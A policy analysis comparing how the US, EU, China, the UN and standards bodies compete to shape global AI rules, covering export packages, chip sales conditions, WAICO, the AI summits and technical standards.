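Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting its requirements for general-purpose models, while Meta refused and X accepted only the safety chapter. The signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed how these companies test their models, because several had published similar safety policies before the code existed. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed or changed a model worldwide after an order from the EU.

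### American packages and Chinese open models

A government that buys a complete AI system also gets its security settings, along with the supplier's terms of use and decisions about what the model will refuse to do. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports is meant to ensure that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as CyberScoop quotes it.

Under the resulting programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions. The US government presumes that a package is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of the value of its hardware. No member or local partner may come from a "country of concern" such as China, and a package can't include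 Chinese open-weight models. The security measures should meet American standards or comparable ones. In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide the model, but only for its own country, so Mistral could in principle join a package for France but not one for Morocco.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups from 78 applications. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, the winners get government help with selling, not contracts. That help can include faster review of export licences, as well as referrals for finance. Pillsbury gives the example of ExportAI, a scheme the US Export-Import Bank launched in May.

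In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft, for example, was already selling cloud services almost everywhere. To show that the programme spreads American influence, the government would need to find buyers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese technology, and it is too early to do that.

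China's main AI export is its open-weight models. They are free to download, so governments can get them without a trade deal. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier ones on American models. The American action plan recognises that open models can become global standards and have strategic value, and encourages American companies to publish more of them.

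Some Chinese rules spread abroad through Chinese AI models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. But users can retrain an open model, as the American company Perplexity did when it published a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to answer questions the original avoided.

American and Chinese AI suppliers have different kinds of power over their customers. An American company can cut off access to a model that it runs on its own servers, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June. China can't switch off a copy of Qwen running in Singapore, though Alibaba can stop publishing new versions, as it did with Qwen 4. Chinese open models probably give Beijing more influence over habits and prices than over governments in a crisis. Beijing would have more power if other countries depended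 on Chinese data centres, but Huawei doesn't yet have many AI chips to export.

### Conditions on chip sales

A country that can't get enough advanced chips elsewhere may accept rules it would otherwise reject. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to apply such rules to nearly every country with its "AI diffusion" rule, which limited how many chips most countries could import. Large cloud companies could get broader permission if they met American security standards and kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and 18 close partner countries.

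The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on rented chips, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* (in Chinese). The administration still sets conditions, but it negotiates many of them separately. When the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN buy Nvidia chips in November 2025, both had to meet security and reporting requirements. This approach lets Washington ask more of the UAE than of Japan, but it leaves other countries without a general standard to adopt in advance.

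These conditions have changed what buyers do. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the company began removing Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In July 2025 Malaysia started requiring permits for exports and onward shipments of American AI chips, which put part of American policy into Malaysian law.

Most of the conditions are meant to stop China from getting chips or secrets. They don't require a buyer in Riyadh to test whether its models could escape human control. Washington could add that requirement before it approves the next instalment of chips.

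### China's new organisation

In July 2025 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries, and it gives the UN a central role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. They included China, Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU member. Eight more countries, including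 Vietnam and Iran, had signed by the end of July, according to the Chinese outlet Yicai.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The law professor Magliveras (2026) considers whether WAICO might produce binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore in its own talks. In July China's foreign ministry was still promising to get WAICO running soon, according to a headline beside another Chinese report.

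Joining requires little of a state, and members may get something for it. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than 28 for each of WAICO's other 36 signatories if they took every place. The training won't transform any country's industry, but a poor country may prefer it to the American export programme because it is free, while the programme's customers have to pay.

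WAICO gives Beijing a place to write model laws or standards without American objections. Its members gain no power over OpenAI or Anthropic unless they are willing to bargain jointly over access to their markets. Several members also cooperate with the West. Kenya, for example, was a founding member of an American-led network of AI safety institutes.

### The United Nations and the summits

The UN has almost universal membership but little power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss policy. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can inform policy through its reports but isn't allowed to prescribe it, so it would need a new mandate to draft a treaty.

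The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that is open to countries outside Europe. It creates legal duties for states that ratify it (GPPi, 2026), but largely exempts national security. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that one analyst thought the EU signed partly to "internationalise the AI Act".

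A series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their frontier models. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, which suggests that a public deadline can get companies to act even without a law. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

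More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | Progress |
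|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 37 signatories by the end of July 2026 | Its Council makes decisions, but their legal force is unclear | Not yet running in July |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish assessments | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss policy | Sessions set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify it | Bind those states | Open for signature since September 2024 |
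| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Agree voluntary pledges | Four main summits held, with the next in 2027 |

After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Uuk. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and he would have to sign any treaty before the Senate could vote on it.

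### Technical standards

Standards are voluntary documents that describe how to make, test or manage something, but they can become nearly compulsory when governments or buyers refer to them. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. In the EU, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the matching part of the AI Act. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because Europe's standards bodies missed their original deadlines.

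Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Engineers and officials from each country negotiate a draft, and countries that send more experts write more of the text. Each country, including China and the United States, then has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 40 participating countries vote, 11 can block it. A company can earn royalties if a standard includes its patented method.

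Chinese companies have used standards to shape other countries' rules on surveillance. By 2019, firms including ZTE and Dahua had proposed facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. In its action plan, the US government criticises this and promises to counter Chinese influence in such bodies. Its export programme promotes American cybersecurity standards without needing a vote in those bodies, by favouring export packages that meet them.

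Standards for frontier models are still limited. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes the procedures a company should have for managing AI risks. An auditor can certify that the company has them, but that doesn't show that its model is safe. There is no agreed test for loss of control that a standards body could adopt.

### What each side is asking for

The table draws on the American action plan and export programme, China's 2025 plan and Xi's July speech, the AI Act, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. The African Union's strategy covers its 55 members, most of which have very little computing power, though the union doesn't represent all developing countries.

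| | Safety | Sovereignty | Openness | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests for security risks, mostly by agreement with companies | No global regulator, and allies that match American controls | American open-weight models, but no Chinese ones in its export packages | Sales of American technology |
| China | Human control of AI and wider agreement on risks | No stretching of "national security" to restrict technology | Open-source cooperation | Training and infrastructure for poorer countries |
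| EU | Legal duties, strictest for the most powerful models | European law for foreign suppliers too | Lighter duties for most open models | Wider use of AI that people can trust |
| African Union | Rules suited to African societies | African control of African data | Better access to data and technology | Electricity, computing power and skills |

InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026, in Greek) reports that Xi objects to stretching "national security". He is mainly complaining about American export controls, but China also restricts technology for security reasons, and in October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI. The African Union has a different worry about sovereignty. A country that stores its citizens' health records in a foreign cloud may lose control of them, whether Amazon or Huawei owns the cloud.

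UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many developing countries would benefit more from a seat if they also got electricity and chips. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI by consensus. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI skills and capacity, also by consensus, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. Poorer countries therefore don't have to choose a side to ask for help.

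### Whether the builder writes the rules

The EU can fine American developers, which is a counterexample to the Trump administration's assumption that whoever builds the most AI will set its rules. But the EU can regulate only what companies want to sell there. The AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, as well as research on a model before it goes on the market. If a laboratory kept its strongest model for its own research and sold only a weaker one, the EU would have little authority over the stronger one.

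The United States has the most advanced AI companies and opposes global regulation. Its companies still set rules for users abroad through their terms of use and the way they train their models. A doctor in Nairobi who asks Claude about a dangerous virus gets an answer shaped by decisions Anthropic made in San Francisco. The US government itself has more success blocking international rules than writing them. It can keep American companies out of a global pact, which would then not cover most of the world's frontier models.

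China builds models a few months behind the best and has recruited dozens of countries to an organisation, but none of those countries can make an American laboratory change its plans. I think a lead in AI gives a state something close to a veto over global rules, but to write rules that others obey, it needs a market, an input they depend on or an organisation they want to join.

### If capabilities keep rising quickly

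Slow methods of making rules would then fall further behind. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, while a frontier model is outdated within one. The EU can act faster because its AI law already exists, but it needs more people who can test frontier models. UN reports can't stop anyone from building dangerous AI, but they might help governments agree on what is dangerous.

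Conditions on chips would probably matter most, because they can apply before training starts and can take effect quickly, as the November rule did three days after its release. Like any fixed limit on computing power, they would weaken over time, so Washington would have to keep lowering its thresholds or monitor smaller data centres too.

Conditions on chip exports also don't cover the United States, which has the most chips, because American companies don't need export licences to train models at home. If Washington made safety tests a condition of chip sales abroad, a laboratory in Riyadh would be legally required to run tests that no federal law requires of OpenAI.
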